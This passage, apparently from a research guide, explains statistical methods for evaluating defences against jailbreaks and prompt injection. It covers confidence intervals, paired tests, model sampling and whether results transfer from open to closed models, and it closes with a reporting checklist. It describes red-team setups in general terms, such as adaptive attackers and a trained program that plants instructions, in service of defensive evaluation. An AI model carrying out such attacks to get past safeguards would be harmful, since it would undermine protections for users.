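Most readers will want to know how far a measured rate could be from the true one. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The usual textbook formula for a success rate p in n attempts is

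p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

This works badly when successes are rare. For two successes in 50 attempts, it gives a range from −1.4% to 9.4%. For none in 50, it gives 0% to 0%, as if the evaluator had proved that the attack never works. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several methods on simulated evaluations and found that this formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

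[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The extra terms pull the centre of the interval towards 50% and keep its ends between 0% and 100%. They matter less as n grows.

| Successful attacks | Measured ASR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 2 of 50 | 4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 0 of 500 | 0% | 0% to 0.8% |
| 20 of 500 | 4% | 2.6% to 6.1% |

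Some reports give a one-sided upper limit instead of a two-sided interval. If none of 50 attacks succeed, that limit is about 6%. The evaluator should therefore say whether the reported limit is one-sided or two-sided.

Fifty attempts on each defence are too few to show that a defence with no successful attacks is better than one with two. If two defences are equally good and two attacks succeed in total, both will be against the same defence about half the time.

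### Comparing outcomes on the same prompts

Sending the same prompts to two defences makes it easier to detect a difference between them. Suppose 30 of 100 attacks succeed against one defence and 20 of 100 against the other. If each defence received a different set of prompts, two equally good defences would show a gap at least this large about 10% of the time.

If both defences are tested on the same 100 prompts, the evaluator can compare them with McNemar's test, which ignores prompts that had the same outcome against both. Suppose 18 attacks beat both defences, 12 beat only the first and two beat only the second. If the defences were equally good, each of the 14 attacks that beat only one would be equally likely to beat either, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only 1.3% of the time. The attack success rates differ by ten percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly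 three to 17 points.

The totals alone are not enough for this test. If eight attacks had beaten both defences, 22 only the first and 12 only the second, the totals would still be 30 and 20, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. A report should therefore give the number of prompts on which each defence did better. Dang and colleagues found that TERM stopped 103 attacks and let 56 new ones succeed. If the attacks were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

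Attacks are often not independent, because researchers build several from one harmful request or sample several answers to one prompt. Ten answers to each of 50 prompts make 500 answers, but if a prompt always has the same outcome, the extra nine answers add no information. With m answers per prompt and a correlation r between answers to the same prompt, the equivalent number of independent answers is roughly

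total answers / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

At r = 0.6, the 500 answers carry about as much information as 78 independent ones. The simplest solution is to calculate an average for each harmful request and treat those averages as the data. With few requests, the interval can still be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for grouped questions was unreliable in small tests, while a Bayesian model that included the groups worked well.

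Repeated answers are still useful because they show how the risk is spread across prompts. Suppose 4% of prompts always succeed against one defence and the rest never do, while every prompt succeeds 4% of the time against another. Both defences have an ASR of 4% for single answers. If an attacker sends each prompt 50 times, 4% of prompts succeed at least once against the first defence and about 87% do against the second.

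Making many comparisons also produces false discoveries. An evaluator who tests seven useless defences on five models, each against the undefended baseline, should expect one or two of the 35 results to be significant at the 5% level by chance. Naming the main comparison in advance helps, and so does correcting for the number of tests.

### Counting models as well as prompts

An interval based on prompts describes the model that received them. It says nothing about how much the result would change on another model.

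*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, explains that intervals for the second are wider because they also account for variation in which questions end up in the test. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

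The same problem applies to a claim about models in general, where the sample is the models rather than the questions. In the invented table, the white-box defence did better on all three shared models. If neither defence were better in general, and each were equally likely to do better on any given model, the same defence would do better on all three 25% of the time. For five models the figure is 6.3%, and for six it is 3.1%. By this test, at least six models have to give the same result before a general claim passes the usual 5% level. Sending another 10,000 prompts to the original three models would make their results more precise, but the sample would still be three models.

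A test that uses the size of each difference can sometimes work with fewer models, but its results can be very uncertain. If a defence's advantages on three models are 15, 2 and −5 points, the mean is 4 points and a standard 95% interval runs from about −21 to 29. If all three advantages are exactly 5 points, as in the invented table, the same formula gives an interval of zero width, which clearly understates the uncertainty.

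Shah and colleagues trained an attacker program to plant instructions that each defended model would follow. Activation consistency training (ACT) held up better than bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) on four of the five models. If each method were equally likely to do better on any given model, a split of 4 to 1 or 5 to 0, in either direction, would occur 37.5% of the time. The results for individual models may be reliable, but five models are too few to establish that ACT is usually better.

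All these calculations treat the models as a random sample, but evaluators pick models that are popular and fit on their hardware. Some of these models, like Vicuna and Llama 2, are closely related.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The table grades claims from narrow to broad. A checkpoint is one exact version of a model's weights.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The defence works on this checkpoint | Results with and without the defence on that version, with intervals and an adaptive attack |
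| It works on this model family | The same tests on several sizes and at least two releases |
| It works on open-weight chat models of this kind | A definition of "this kind" written before the tests, and consistent results on at least six models with different base models |
| It works on a named closed model | Results with and without the defence on that model, from the developer or an outsider with enough access |
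| It works on closed models in general | Such results on closed models from several developers |

Claims about a model family need evidence across model sizes. For example, Dang and colleagues tested TERM on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. These tests support a claim about Qwen3 better than one about future Qwen models.

For the third claim, "this kind" might mean chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that answer without a reasoning trace. The report should include the worst result as well as the average. If the defence works on five models and fails on the sixth, readers need to know which one failed so they can judge whether their own model resembles it.

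Usually only the company can provide the evidence for the fourth claim. None of the evidence described here is enough to establish the fifth. Anthropic and Google have each tested probes on their own models, but they used different attacks and measures, so their results can't be combined into a general rate.

### Inferring from open models to closed ones

Most readers of a paper on white-box defences probably care about the large closed models and will be tempted to apply the results to those models. One argument for doing so is that closed and open models are similar. Both generate text one token at a time, probably use much the same kinds of layers, and go through similar stages of training. OpenAI and Google also release open-weight models, which may share methods with their closed ones.

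There is some evidence that refusal works similarly across models. Shah and colleagues cite research that found a single direction controlling refusal in the hidden states of instruction-tuned models, and other research that found a comparable direction in a reasoning model. If closed models also have such a direction, a defence that reads their hidden states could find it.

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that academic researchers should concentrate on open models, mainly for reproducibility. They add that open models are becoming capable enough to stand in for closed ones, and that attacks developed on open models in 2023 worked on the largest closed models of the time. This suggests that open and closed models shared weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence that defences transfer,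 because a defence has to work almost every time and an attacker needs only one success.

Results on open models may not carry over to closed ones because of differences in scale, safety training and filters. The flagship closed models are probably much larger than most of the models tested, and a threshold or layer chosen on a small model may not suit them. Differences in safety training may matter more. Wang and colleagues suspect that weak safety training made the gradient-based defences less effective on Vicuna. If so, these defences might work better on a closed model with stronger training, so tests on open models could either overstate or understate a defence's effectiveness on closed ones.

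Filters make it especially hard to predict how much a defence would help a closed product. Suppose a defence cuts the ASR on an open model from 40% to 10%, stopping three-quarters of successful attacks. The same proportional cut would lower a closed product's ASR from 2% to 0.5%, but the attacks in that 2% have already got past the company's training and filters. If the defence detects the same kinds of attack as the filters, it may stop none of them.

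Schwinn and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They acknowledge that simplified tests can create a false sense of security, because real attackers face a system of filters and monitoring and may find weaknesses outside the model. However, they point out that companies updated some closed models to resist the 2023 attacks, and outsiders still can't tell whether the models themselves became more robust.

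Direct evidence on whether defences transfer is scarce. The closest example is earlier work, cited by Shah and colleagues, that found BCT slightly better than ACT on the open Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 and the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that a ranking can carry over from a company's open models to its closed one. But ACT had a small, uncertain lead on the newer Gemma-4-E4B, so the ranking may not hold even across Gemma generations. BCT and ACT are also training-time defences, so the example is only indirectly relevant to defences that run while the model answers.

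The ranking of defences on a single model can also change with the attack. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT was clearly better than ACT against fixed prompt injections, but against the trained attacker, injections succeeded 57.4% of the time with BCT and 37.0% with ACT. Inferring from an open model to a closed one assumes that both the defence and the attacks carry over.

An evaluator can check how well results on some open models predict results on another by leaving out one model at a time. With SafeDecoding, the average ASR was 4.9% across Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Falcon, but 56.2% on the fifth model, Dolphin. Dolphin is a hard case because it is uncensored, but a closed flagship model could be just as unusual in other ways.

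On this evidence, results from open models can help a developer choose which defences to test first. They can also support a prediction about whether a defence will help, but not a success rate for a closed model. An evaluator could reasonably conclude, "The defence lowered the ASR on all six open models, so we expect it to help on closed models with similar safety training, but nobody has tested this." If the evaluator publishes a specific prediction, a developer with access can later check it.

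Schwinn and colleagues propose research interfaces that would keep fixed versions of closed models available for a guaranteed period. This would make tests of black-box defences easier to repeat, but white-box defences would still need deeper access to the models.

### A reporting checklist

Official guidance on AI evaluation only partly covers this kind of report. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sets out draft practices for language-model benchmarks and was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July that leaves out safeguard testing and the interpretation of results. The checklist below draws partly on recommendations by Chouldechova and colleagues and by Schwinn and colleagues.

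| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Access | Every internal quantity the defence reads or changes, for set-up and while running |
| Models | Exact versions, base models, test dates and reasons for choosing them |
| Settings | Chat template, system prompt, precision, sampling, answer limit, reasoning level and software versions |
| Calibration | The data used to choose thresholds and layers, and how it differs from the test data |
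| Harmful requests | Their source, and the rule that a harmful answer would break |
| Attacker | Knowledge of the defence, access to the model, feedback, attempts and computing time |
| Counting rule | Answers per prompt, and how many must be harmful for a success |
| Judge | Exact version, and its error rates for each model and defence |
| Results | Counts, undefended baselines and intervals for each model, with averages only over shared models |
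| Harmless requests | False positives on ordinary and borderline requests, and the quality of the answers |
| Cost | Delay, memory and time per token |
| Gaps | "Not applicable", "not tested" or "failed", with the reason |
| Claim | The main comparison chosen in advance, and the broadest claim the evidence supports |
| Records | The prompt, answer, verdict and detector score for every attempt |

Software versions are worth reporting because details such as the chat template can depend on the library and its version, as Schwinn and colleagues note. Full records matter because a summary often can't be corrected later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the saved data from earlier work was not detailed enough. If the records contain working jailbreaks, the evaluator can share them only with other researchers.

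### A sample statement

The short statement below would go at the front of a report, and the methods section would give the judge's error rates and other details. The defence, models and results are invented.

> Defence D reads hidden states at every token. The laboratory ran it on Model A-8B (v1.2) and Model B-20B (v2.0) in 16-bit precision with greedy decoding, after setting thresholds on 2,000 separate harmless prompts. An attacker with the weights, code and detector scores made up to 100 attempts at each of 200 harmful requests. The defence reduced the share of requests with at least one successful attempt from 62% (95% interval 55–68%) to 12% (8–17%) on Model A, and from 30% (24–37%) to 9% (6–14%) on Model B. It blocked 4% (3–5%) of 1,000 borderline harmless requests on A and 6% (5–8%) on B, and slowed both models by 7% per token. The laboratory could not apply the defence to Model C,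 a closed model, because its provider exposes no hidden states.
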